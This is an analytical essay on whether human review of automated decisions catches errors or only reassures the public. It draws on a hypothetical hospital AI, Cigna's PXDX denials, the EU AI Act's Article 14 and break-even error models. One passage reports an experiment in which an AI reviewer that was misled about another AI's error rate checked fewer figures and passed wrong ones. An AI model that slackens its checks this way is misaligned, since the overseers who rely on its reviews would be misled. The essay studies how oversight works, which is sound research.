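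PXDX is a fixed list of matching codes, far simpler than DocBot. Its history shows that an organisation can reduce human review to a formality without using sophisticated technology or convincing anyone that the machine is clever. The doctors had little reason to be impressed by PXDX, but they received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

The case supports the critics' first premise much better than their second. The doctor's signature did not reassure van Terheyden, who suspected from the vague wording that she had not looked closely at his case. Patients who do not appeal may also distrust the decision but find it easier to pay. A former Cigna executive said that patients "will grumble but still write a check".

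### Appearance without influence

Whether review reassures people depends on what they can see of it, and what they see may be misleading. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore separate two questions about any automated decision: whether a person can really influence it, and whether a person appears to. The answers give four combinations:

| | A person can influence the decision | No person can influence the decision |
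|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No person appears to be involved | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of a thing, such as the shutter click on a phone that has no shutter. In "skeuomorphic humanity", the imitation is a person who appears to have a say in a decision but doesn't. The paper's example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns away a driver because her insurance card is on her phone and the rules require paper. The driver may hope to persuade the clerk, but the clerk has no power to make exceptions. "Faux automation" is the reverse, as when an app that claimed to read receipts by machine secretly paid people to read them.

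A person may seem to have final control over an automated system but lack it in an emergency. In two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots tried to override the software but could not save their aircraft.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues predict that companies and government agencies will use the appearance of human involvement to win acceptance for automated systems, because many users dislike having no person to deal with. They illustrate the idea with a story, which they warn may not be true, that General Mills sold more cake mix after it left out the dried egg and let customers add a fresh one. They base their prediction about companies on incentives and do not document what any company has done.

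They do not think appearances are always bad. A familiar human face can help people adjust to new technology. Many patients would also want to hear a grave diagnosis from a person, even if a machine had made it and the person could not change it. The law sometimes protects appearances too, for instance when American judges must withdraw from a case because they might seem biased.

When the software's role is hidden, people may take their complaint to someone who cannot act on it and give up before they reach someone who can. And if a town's residents believe that caseworkers decide who receives benefits, they have no reason to debate whether they want software to decide.

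BetterTogether's doctors are hard to place in the table. They have the formal authority to change DocBot's plans, which puts them under manifest humanity. But if they never have time to read the plans, their patients are in much the same position as the driver at the counter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that both influence and appearance come in degrees. A hospital can move from one box towards the other as its doctors get busier, even if its rules and what patients see stay the same.

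All this explains how review could reassure people without correcting errors, but doesn't show that this happens. The evidence most often cited is Aoki's survey experiment on nursing care in Japan, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) summarise in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. People were more likely to trust a care plan prepared with AI over one prepared without it if told that a human was still in the decision loop. But they may have assumed that this human would catch mistakes. In that case, they accepted the AI because they expected fewer errors, and might have changed their minds if they had learned that the review caught no mistakes.

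### What European policymakers wanted

The premise about motive has good support in Europe, where policymakers have said openly that they want more AI. In a 2020 white paper quoted by Laux and colleagues, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and hoped that regulation would give citizens the confidence to use it. Laux concludes that regulators treat trust as an end in itself, alongside safety and protecting people's rights, because people who trust a technology use it more.

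*Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the AI Act as passed promotes the uptake of "trustworthy" AI but sets no explicit goal for how much people should trust it. The meaning of "trustworthy" therefore matters. Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal equated trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks. A high-risk system could be sold if its remaining risks were acceptable, and in many cases its developer could judge this without an outside auditor.

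The paper argues that this confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Calling a risk acceptable is partly a value judgment, and the developers who would usually make it have a commercial interest in the answer. Citizens might judge the same risk differently. To be trustworthy, a system and the institution that uses it have to keep earning trust through controls, communication and accountability, which nobody can certify in advance. An assessment before DocBot goes on sale may show that its software lets doctors reject a plan, but not that BetterTogether's doctors will still be reading the plans two years later.

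The expert guidelines that preceded the EU AI Act list "human agency and oversight" among seven requirements for trustworthy AI, so human review helps a system qualify as trustworthy. If a developer can meet that requirement by making review possible, people may come to trust the system before anyone has measured how many errors reviewers catch. Laux warns that such trust would be misplaced and could harm the people who hold it.

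*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024) gives a more favourable reading of the Act. Patients cannot inspect DocBot themselves, so they have to rely on signs that someone competent has done it. One such sign is the CE marking, which the Act requires on high-risk systems, and regulators supervise the certification behind it. On this view the Act divides the work of judging AI between experts and everyone else, which is sensible and probably unavoidable. But patients can rely on the marking only for what the assessment covered, and Article 14 does not require human reviewers to catch any particular share of errors.

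### A reassuring effect and a reassuring purpose

European policymakers wanted people to adopt AI and required human review, but they did not necessarily require review to encourage adoption. They may also have expected it to make AI safer. A government that wants people to adopt AI has reason both to publicize human review and to make sure that reviewers catch errors.

The text of Article 14 fits that innocent explanation fairly well. Laux observes that it requires much more than nominal involvement. Legislators who wanted only to reassure the public could have asked for a signature. They would be unlikely to have named automation bias, because doing so draws attention to the main reason a signature might be worthless.

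The European Parliament had proposed that people should not interfere with a system if doing so "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", but the final article contains no such exception. Laux notes that aviation designers have steadily reduced manual control for the sake of safety, and that some manufacturers let the automated system overrule the pilot. A critic could argue that if the legislators had cared only about errors, they would probably have kept the exception. The legislators may, however, have doubted that a reviewer could know in advance which interventions would make matters worse, and they may also have wanted people to stay in control for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

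Policymakers' response to learning that review is failing would be better evidence of its purpose. Suppose a health ministry learned that reviewers were missing nearly all of DocBot's errors. If it changed the procedure or withdrew the system, reducing errors was evidently part of what it wanted from review. If it changed nothing and kept telling patients that a doctor checks every plan, it would be hard to deny that it valued review for the reassurance.

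Human review rules meant to protect patients can also fail to do so, as in the Cigna case. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect company doctors to examine patients' records and use their expertise, a process that helps prevent unfair denials. According to former Cigna employees, the company kept the doctor's signature but dropped the examination to save money. PXDX's creator said that manually reviewing every denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

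## The view that oversight serves accountability, explanation and dignity

Cigna paid for Nick van Terheyden's blood test only after he appealed to an independent reviewer. The appeal corrected an error, but it could have been worthwhile even if he had lost, because someone would have considered his objection and owed him an answer. People who defend human oversight on these grounds can accept that reviewers catch few mistakes, since they think correcting errors is only one reason to keep a person involved. Even if no doctor could find a mistake in DocBot's plans, a patient might still want someone to explain her plan, hear her objections and take responsibility if the treatment harmed her.

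### Nine roles for a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision:

- Corrective: the person fixes wrong outputs, counteracts bias or adapts an output to unusual circumstances. A program may assume that a patient can have a blood transfusion, and a doctor can adjust its advice for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one.
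- Resilience: the person limits the damage when the system breaks down, as a pilot does by taking over when the autopilot sends a plane into a nosedive.
- Justificatory: the person gives reasons, as a judge does for the length of a prison sentence.
- Dignitary: the person shows respect for whoever the decision affects. A court might keep human judges for sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.
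- Accountability: the person answers for the result, as a doctor does who takes advice from software but makes the final decision.
- Stand-in: the person's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. An agency might respond to complaints by having an official sign every decision, without saying what the official should check.
- Friction: the person slows the system down. A regulator could require human approval for each high-frequency trade.
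- Warm body: the person keeps a job. Fighter pilots, for example, resist the idea that drones can replace them.
- Interface: the person helps others use the system, as a tax adviser does by entering a client's details and explaining the result.

One person often fills several of these roles. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer a questionnaire, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud. If those reviewers also get many cases wrong, the people they accuse will need an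 explanation and a way to object.

Crootof and colleagues complain that even lawmakers who deliberately require a person rarely say which role they have in mind. Different roles call for different powers. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs insight into how the system reached them but not the power to change them. Someone kept only to take the blame needs neither. The driver of an automated truck might be there to handle emergencies, to preserve a job or to be held liable after a crash, and nobody can judge whether she is doing well without knowing which.

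The stated purpose of human oversight can also be misleading. Professionals who want to keep their jobs may say they are needed to catch errors. If errors were the only concern, lawmakers could consider requiring a better algorithm instead.

Crootof and colleagues examined the 2021 draft of the AI Act and had to infer the reviewer's role from the draft's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which the final Article 14 shares. They concluded that the drafters wanted both to correct errors and to protect dignity, but used the methods of product safety law for both. A regulator can count the injuries a medical device causes much more easily than the times a system treats someone without respect.

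### Who answers for the decision

Accountability, contestability and dignity can each justify review that removes few errors, but it is less clear that they can justify review that changes nothing. Imagine three doctors at BetterTogether who have never changed one of DocBot's plans. The first has no authority to change them. The second has the authority but defers to DocBot because she does not understand how it works. The third has the authority, understands how DocBot works and listens carefully to every patient, but she always agrees with DocBot.

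A person who is accountable for a decision must explain it to others and face consequences if it was wrong. According to Crootof and colleagues, holding someone accountable can be fair when that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The doctor without authority does not meet that standard. If the hospital blamed her anyway, she would be a "liability sponge", Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a failure. She would also be a moral crumple zone if blaming her protected the hospital. American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots.

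A 2017 collision at sea shows that someone can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The captain of the destroyer USS John McCain used its new navigation system in manual mode because the system was prone to errors. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer control of the steering without realising it. The ship hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

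Overruling an algorithm can also be too risky, even for someone with the formal authority to do it. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. Appriss, which makes the algorithm, insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even if she has good reason to think the score is wrong.

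The doctor who does not understand DocBot cannot explain why it chose a plan. She could still answer for relying on it if she knew its record with similar patients, much as doctors answer for prescribing drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. If she defers to it without knowing that record, she can answer only for being careless.

The doctor who always agrees preserves accountability better than explanation or dignity, because she could have rejected any plan. The hospital can ask her to justify each wrong plan she approved. Her patients therefore have someone who answers for errors, although they suffer as many as AutoMedica's patients do.

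The people who chose the system and set the doctors' schedules should also have to answer for it. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for dividing duties between a system's providers and users, so that nobody was really responsible for how people and machines worked together. The final Act partly addresses this by placing duties on deployers.

### Whether an objection can change the outcome

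A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it and have it reviewed by someone able to change it. Laux distinguishes two points at which a reviewer might intervene. "First-degree" reviewers influence the original decision, as BetterTogether's doctors do by checking a plan before treatment starts. "Second-degree" reviewers correct decisions afterwards, through appeals or audits. At Meta, human moderators help decide which posts to remove, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

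The doctor without authority cannot offer her patients this, although she can pass their objections to someone with the power to act. The doctor who does not understand DocBot can do more. If a patient tells her he refuses transfusions, she can change his plan without knowing how DocBot arrived at it. But she cannot tell him which facts DocBot relied on, so he may not know what to dispute.

The doctor who always agrees may still make decisions contestable, if she is willing to change a plan but has never heard a good reason to. DocBot gets nine plans in ten right, so if its errors are unrelated, there is a 35% chance that any ten plans are all correct, but only about a 0.5% chance that any fifty are. A doctor who has approved fifty plans without a change has therefore almost certainly let an error through. If patients had objected to all fifty, it would be hard to believe that any objection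 could have persuaded her to change their treatment, even though they got a hearing.

Patients also need to know the reasons for a decision if they are to object to it effectively. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) says one of the strongest arguments for human decision-makers is that AI is increasingly opaque and so cannot give the kind of explanation an important decision requires. Opponents respond with what Cox calls the "Better Decision Argument", that people have a right only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

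Adding a human reviewer does not by itself solve the problem of opacity. If the doctor does not understand DocBot, she may invent a plausible medical reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Crootof and colleagues regard such explanations as little more than rationalisation after the fact. A doctor who understands DocBot can explain its plans even if she has no authority to change them, but a patient who learns that his plan rests on a mistake will still need someone who can correct it.

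Appeals may also fail to make decisions more accurate overall. An essay in Psyche points out that they can increase errors as well as reduce them, and argues that appeals over individual exam grades would tend to be regressive. Families with more money and confidence are presumably more likely to appeal, whether or not the grade was wrong. The essay argues for treating an appeal as a complaint that the algorithm itself is faulty, and so as a claim to a "well-calibrated instrument". A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of recovery do recover.

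This kind of appeal could help people who never complain, because one patient's objection might lead the hospital to correct a fault that affects hundreds. But it is a poor substitute for a review of the patient's own case when his problem is unique to him. DocBot could be well calibrated across all patients and still recommend a transfusion to someone who refuses one. A hospital would need both kinds of appeal, and probably different people to hear them, since few bedside doctors could repair DocBot.

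### Whether it matters to be judged by a person

Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from dignity. The stronger version holds that human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane, because it avoids treating someone as an object or a collection of data. The weaker version holds that a person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or hearing an objection. On the weaker version, a doctor who can do none of these things does not protect dignity. Only the stronger version implies that being judged by a person matters even when the result is the same.

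People who find automated decisions degrading may have either version in mind. Participants in the lab study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) found such decisions impersonal and dehumanising, and one complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". That complaint fits the weaker version better, since people negotiate in the hope of a different result.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a political argument for the stronger version. They think that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to being judged themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, but a machine has no such prospect. They conclude that courts will be ready for robot judges when they have robot defendants. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, connects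 this principle to the rule of law, which makes judges subject to the same laws as everyone else.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this is a reason to keep human judgment in some areas even if machines become better "in every utilitarian sense" (by every measure of good consequences). They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that no machine could show mercy even in principle.

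Critics can reply that role-reversibility matters only because it encourages human judges to be careful and fair, so a machine that was already careful and fair would not need it. Some people might also feel freer under a published rule that treats everyone alike than under an official with wide discretion. Crootof and colleagues note that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the view that automated decisions violate dignity "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic".

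The argument is more persuasive for criminal punishment than for medicine, because a judge who sentences someone condemns him on behalf of the community. Patients may want a doctor to treat them as individuals, but they might reasonably give that up for a better chance of recovery.

Even the stronger version gives little support to the doctor without authority, because nobody with power over the plan has considered the patient. The doctor who does not understand DocBot can still consider the patient as an individual, but not if she defers to it automatically. The doctor who always agrees respects his dignity if she thinks seriously about his case and might have decided differently. If she decided to agree before he came in, she is only pretending to listen, and he might find that more insulting than an honest letter from a machine.

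Mercy is harder to reconcile with a reviewer who never changes an output, because showing mercy means imposing less than the usual rule requires. A judge may hear several cases in which nobody deserves mercy, but if she follows an algorithm's recommendation throughout her career, mercy is not a reason to keep her in the role. Mercy also makes errors harder to measure. Suppose a judge releases an elderly man out of mercy, although the algorithm correctly predicts that he will shoplift again. Researchers who looked only at reoffending would count her override as an error, though she might think she was right to release him.

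### Laux's case for distrusting reviewers

Laux argues that reviewers can earn trust if institutions are prepared for them to fail. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's "paradox of democracy", in which democracies build distrust into their institutions through elections, independent courts and the separation of powers. This gives citizens a reason to trust the government without having to trust every official.

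Reviewers may fail because they lack competence or because they have the wrong incentives, for example if they are rushed, bored or dependent on the company they are supposed to check. Laux proposes six principles to guard against this:

- Justification: institutions should give evidence that their reviewers can do the job.
- Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they do not go easy on a company to win repeat business.
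- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, so that one person's bias or self-interest matters less.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single institution should have all the power over oversight.
- Justiciability and accountability: people should be able to appeal or go to court, and negligent reviewers might be liable.
- Transparency: the public should be able to see whether human involvement is real and how well reviewers perform.

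At BetterTogether, this could mean testing the doctors with plans the hospital knows are wrong, publishing the results and letting patients appeal to someone outside the ward. Auditors would also ask why one doctor had never disagreed with DocBot. Patients would not have to assume that their doctor was diligent, because others would probably notice if she was not.

The principles sometimes conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to gain experience. Groups can cancel out their members' biases but can also amplify their errors. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches may guard against bad incentives, but Laux thinks combining judgments would not add much accuracy without a third person.

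Laux derives these principles from democratic theory and has not tested them on reviewers. He expects them to improve incentives but is less certain that all of them would improve competence. He means them mainly for public institutions but thinks they can be relevant to private ones. Cigna's patients already had one such check, the independent review that helped van Terheyden, but the company expected few of them to appeal. Checks that don't depend on a complaint, such as audits and published test results, are therefore especially important.

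### The objection that these purposes excuse ineffective review

A hospital could use accountability and dignity to excuse ineffective oversight. If its doctors catch no errors, it can say they are there to take responsibility, and if they have no authority, it can say patients value the human contact. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of language to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It argues that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without specifying what the person does.

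Organisations may also have legal reasons to use the phrase. Laux observed that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, did not seem to apply if a human reviewer came between an AI's output and the damage. Wilson and colleagues think this gave companies an incentive to claim that a human was in the loop without being more specific.

Gaube and colleagues avoid the problem by counting oversight as effective only if it reduces harm. But unless the lack of a hearing is itself a harm, their definition gives a hospital no credit for hearing a patient whose plan turns out to be right. Defenders of the broader view can instead reply that each purpose sets its own test, and that nominal oversight will usually fail it:

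- For accountability, the hospital should be able to name the person who could have stopped a wrong plan, and say what happened after one harmed a patient.
- For contestability, it can publish how often objections change a plan, and test its doctors with objections that it knows to be sound.
- For explanation, it can compare what doctors tell patients with what DocBot actually relied on.
- For dignity, which is the hardest to measure, it can at least show that a doctor with authority had time to consider the patient's case.

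Wilson and colleagues ask what effect the human in the loop is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. Both questions apply to hearings as well as errors. The hospital has to state the intended effect in advance. Otherwise it can choose whichever purpose its doctors happen to serve. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators require the designers and users of a system to state the person's role. Those who defended their answer well could face less scrutiny, and those who refused to answer or gave a false answer could face fines. The In-Mind article likewise says organisations should settle the purpose of oversight before they design it.

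If BetterTogether keeps its doctors for the hearings even though they miss DocBot's errors, it still needs another way to protect patients from wrong plans, such as testing DocBot more thoroughly before using it.

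## When a reviewer lowers the error rate and when a reviewer raises it

Three numbers determine whether BetterTogether's patients receive fewer wrong plans than AutoMedica's: DocBot's accuracy (a), the doctors' catch rate (h) and their false override rate (f). A high catch rate is not enough on its own, because the more accurate DocBot is, the fewer wrong plans there are for the doctors to correct and the more correct ones they can wrongly override.

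### The break-even condition

DocBot gets a share 1 − a of its plans wrong. The doctors correct a share h of those, so (1 − a)(1 − h) remain. They also turn a share f of the correct plans into wrong ones, which adds a × f. The error rate after review is therefore:

(1 − a)(1 − h) + a × f

Without review, the error rate would be 1 − a. Review lowers it only if the errors the doctors correct, (1 − a) × h, outnumber the errors they introduce, a × f. Dividing both by f × (1 − a) gives the condition:

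h / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct, which are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 49 to 1 at 98%. If DocBot gets 90% of plans right, its reviewers lower the error rate only if they are more than nine times as likely to change a wrong plan as to spoil a correct one.

Suppose the doctors catch 50% of wrong plans and spoil 5% of correct ones, a ratio of ten. For every 1,000 plans, the results are:

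| DocBot's accuracy | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 96% | 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The doctors are equally skilled in every row, but they remove 60 errors in the first and add 39 in the last. Their review leaves the number of errors unchanged when DocBot's accuracy is h / (h + f), or about 91%. Patients still benefit when DocBot improves, since the last column keeps falling. But it can't fall below 50, because the doctors would spoil one plan in twenty even if DocBot were perfect.

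In practice, the doctors' two rates would probably change as DocBot improved. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a doctor who sees one wrong plan in fifty may catch a smaller share than one who sees one in ten. She may also spoil fewer good plans as she comes to trust DocBot, which makes the net effect hard to predict.

What a reviewer believes about the AI's accuracy can matter as much as the accuracy itself. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked the figures in short financial briefs drafted by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Human reviewers may react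 less sharply.

### A reviewer who ignores the AI

Suppose a doctor writes her own plan without considering DocBot's, and uses hers whenever the two differ. The plans her patients receive will be as accurate as she is, however good DocBot is. If she gets 80% of plans right, 200 in every 1,000 will be wrong.

If each plan is again a choice between two treatments and her mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, she would catch 80% of its errors. The hospital could truthfully advertise that rate, even though its patients would receive twice as many wrong plans as AutoMedica's. If she and DocBot tended to fail on the same patients, she would correct fewer wrong plans and spoil fewer right ones, and patients would still receive 200 wrong plans.

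She can do better than either she or DocBot would alone only if she knows when to defer to it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes why critics doubt that people can do this. Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to make better decisions than their experts, then ask those experts to correct it.

### When one error is worse than another

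The break-even condition counts every error equally, which is often wrong in medicine. To allow for this, multiply the right-hand side by the cost of a spoiled output divided by the cost of a missed error:

h / f > a / (1 − a) × (cost of a spoiled output / cost of a missed error)

At 98% accuracy, the doctors in the table correct 10 plans and spoil 49. Review is then worthwhile if a missed error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a spoiled plan.

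Suppose that two of DocBot's 20 wrong plans would kill the patient and the other 18 would slow recovery. The doctors correct both deadly plans and eight of the others, and the 49 good plans they spoil each lead to an unnecessary blood test. The number of wrong plans rises from 20 to 59, but two patients survive who would otherwise have died. Most hospitals and most patients would accept the extra errors to save those two lives.

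The argument fails if the doctors' own mistakes are just as serious. If two of the 49 spoiled plans were fatal, the review would have saved no lives on balance and would have added minor errors. A hospital that defends review on these grounds has to know how serious both DocBot's mistakes and its doctors' mistakes are. It should also decide how to weigh them before it sees the results, so that it can't choose weights that make the review look worthwhile.

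Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this cost in a rule for software that reads figures from documents. If a figure has a probability q of being correct, an error costs L, a review costs c and a reviewed figure is still wrong with probability r, then review pays only if:

q < 1 − r − c / L

Suppose a clerk charges €1 to check a figure and leaves 1% of checked figures wrong. If an error costs €100, a figure is worth checking when it is less than 98% likely to be correct. If an error costs €10, the threshold is 89%, and if it costs €1, no figure is worth checking. A company that sends a clerk every figure less than 95% likely to be correct, regardless of what an error would cost, will check some figures needlessly and miss some expensive errors.

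The rule assumes that r stays the same however reliable the software is. That assumption fits a clerk who reads each figure afresh, but not one who mostly trusts the screen. When review is free, the rule reduces to checking whenever the clerk is more accurate than the software.

Even a reviewer who never spoils a correct output may spend more time checking than she saves. In a model by Lijo, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to repair it, while an error she misses takes up 600 minutes later. Checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them.

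### Skill and suspicion

A reviewer can catch a larger share of the AI's errors just by overriding it more often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to distinguish this tendency to override from skill at spotting errors. The theory describes how people pick out a faint signal from background noise, and for a reviewer the signal is a wrong output.

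Each plan makes the doctor suspicious to some degree, and she overrides it if her suspicion exceeds a certain level. Wrong plans make her more suspicious on average, but some look sensible, and some correct plans look odd. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong plans from correct ones. Her response bias is how readily she overrides a plan at a given level of suspicion. If she becomes readier to override, she will catch more wrong plans but also reject more plans that were correct. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct plans, she needs greater sensitivity, which might come from better training or from facts DocBot lacks.

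Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the threshold, or criterion (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of signals a person detects, F is the share of non-signals the person mistakes for signals, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the doctor acts on every suspicion, H is her catch rate and F is her false override rate. With a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 5%, her sensitivity is about 1.64 and her threshold is about 0.82.

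The theory also gives the best threshold for a reviewer with a given sensitivity. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses this threshold as a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely a given level of suspicion is when the output is wrong than when it is correct. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the doctor should override a plan only when this ratio exceeds a / (1 − a). The ideal threshold applies this cutoff to each plan, whereas the break-even condition applies it to her overrides on average.

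If DocBot is 90% accurate, she would catch about 30% of wrong plans and spoil about 1.5% of correct ones at the ideal threshold, assuming that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width. The number of wrong plans would fall from 100 to about 84, compared with 95 when she caught half of them. Her patients would be better off even though she would catch fewer of DocBot's mistakes, because she would also spoil fewer correct plans.

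If the AI is 98% accurate, the reviewer should change only about two plans in every 1,000, which would reduce the number of wrong plans from 20 to about 19.5. An ideally cautious reviewer never adds errors on average, but with an AI this accurate she can barely reduce them unless she becomes much better at spotting them.

An AI's recommendations can also shift response bias without changing overall accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. All groups were about equally accurate. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was there, while those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Participants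 who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds.

This experiment shows that an accuracy figure can hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. In a criminal investigation, needing less evidence to declare a match could mean more false accusations. The results do not show how well people catch an AI's mistakes, because the signal in this experiment was the theme.

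### Why unfairness is harder to detect

Langer and colleagues count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Signal detection is easier to apply to inaccurate outputs, because it is often possible to establish whether, for example, a patient had pneumonia. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before unfair outputs can be counted.

A reviewer may also be unable to see unfairness in a single case. Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the AI Monster*, imagine a university employee, Unica, who oversees software that scores doctoral applicants on their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. Unica rejects everyone below a certain score unless she suspects the software has been unfair.

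If fairness means treating similar people similarly, Unica cannot assess it from one applicant's file alone. She has to know how the software would have scored someone very like him, and perhaps nobody like him has applied. Baum and colleagues propose a program that creates hypothetical applicants by making small changes to the real applicant's data, then looks for those whose scores differ by more than the university's chosen limit. Unica still has to decide whether a difference is unfair, because there may be a good reason for it.

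Unfairness to a group can be even harder to see. Suppose hiring software rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men. A recruiter who reviews the rejected women one at a time may find a plausible reason for each rejection. The pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore include oversight of combined results over days or weeks, as well as review of individual outputs.

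The choice of standard can determine whether an override counts as a correction. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that there are several definitions of fairness and that no system can satisfy them all. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier imagine hiring software whose maker specifies a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and ask whether the employer's reviewer would have to accept that standard. If she adds a minority candidate to the shortlist to reach the minimum, she corrects an error by the maker's standard but may introduce one by a standard based only on test scores. Nobody can calculate her catch rate or false override rate until someone chooses between the standards.

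### The EduPanel experiment

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts objected to wrong and correct AI outputs. The AI system they studied, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own scores.

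The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the scores that were correct or nearly so, where flagging a score meant rating their agreement with it at 1 or 2 out of 5.

The experts were therefore 4.4 times as likely to flag a wrong score as a correct one. If every flag on a wrong score had corrected it and every flag on a correct score had made it wrong, review would have reduced errors only if the AI was less than about 81% accurate. Errors per 1,000 scores would have fallen from 300 to 238 if the AI was 70% accurate, but risen from 100 to 146 if it was 90% accurate.

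The break-even point also depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. The experts flagged 55% of planted scores that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. The researchers discarded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, so the experts might have caught a smaller share of errors that required outside knowledge. One sign of this is that all 12 experts, when scoring a biology video unaided, missed that it put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, which EduPanel correctly noticed.

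The experts often flagged an error without changing their own score. They revised 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where EduPanel was right. An expert who rejected EduPanel's score could keep the one she had already given, so an unchanged score did not mean she had accepted the error. In many jobs, though, the AI's output takes effect unless the reviewer changes it, so an expert who notices an error and does nothing lets it through. The experiment cannot show how often these experts would have done that, because the scores that counted were their own.

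### Choosing the baseline

On average, the experts' unaided scores were 0.87 points away from the reference scores, and their scores after seeing EduPanel's were 0.73 points away. EduPanel's own scores were 0.55 points away. The AI seems to have helped the experts, but a school that cared only about accuracy might have done better to use the AI's scores alone.

The comparison is imperfect because the experts' figures exclude the scores that the researchers had tampered with, while EduPanel's figure covers all 120 of its original scores. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read EduPanel's comments, which may have biased the reference in EduPanel's favour. If the reference is based only on the experts' unaided scores, the order reverses, and the assisted experts are 0.68 points away while EduPanel is 0.85 points away. But that reference favours the experts because it comes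 from their own judgments. The experts may also have improved partly because they were scoring the same videos a second time.

Even with perfect measurements, whether errors rose or fell can depend on the baseline. Suppose BetterTogether used to have two doctors confer about every patient, and they got 70 plans in 1,000 wrong. It replaces them with DocBot, which is 90% accurate, and one doctor, who catches 50% of DocBot's wrong plans and spoils 5% of its correct ones. The hospital now gets 95 plans in 1,000 wrong, which is 5 fewer than DocBot alone, 105 fewer than one doctor alone, and 25 more than the two doctors. DocBot's maker could advertise either of the first two comparisons, and a patient group could cite the third in a complaint.

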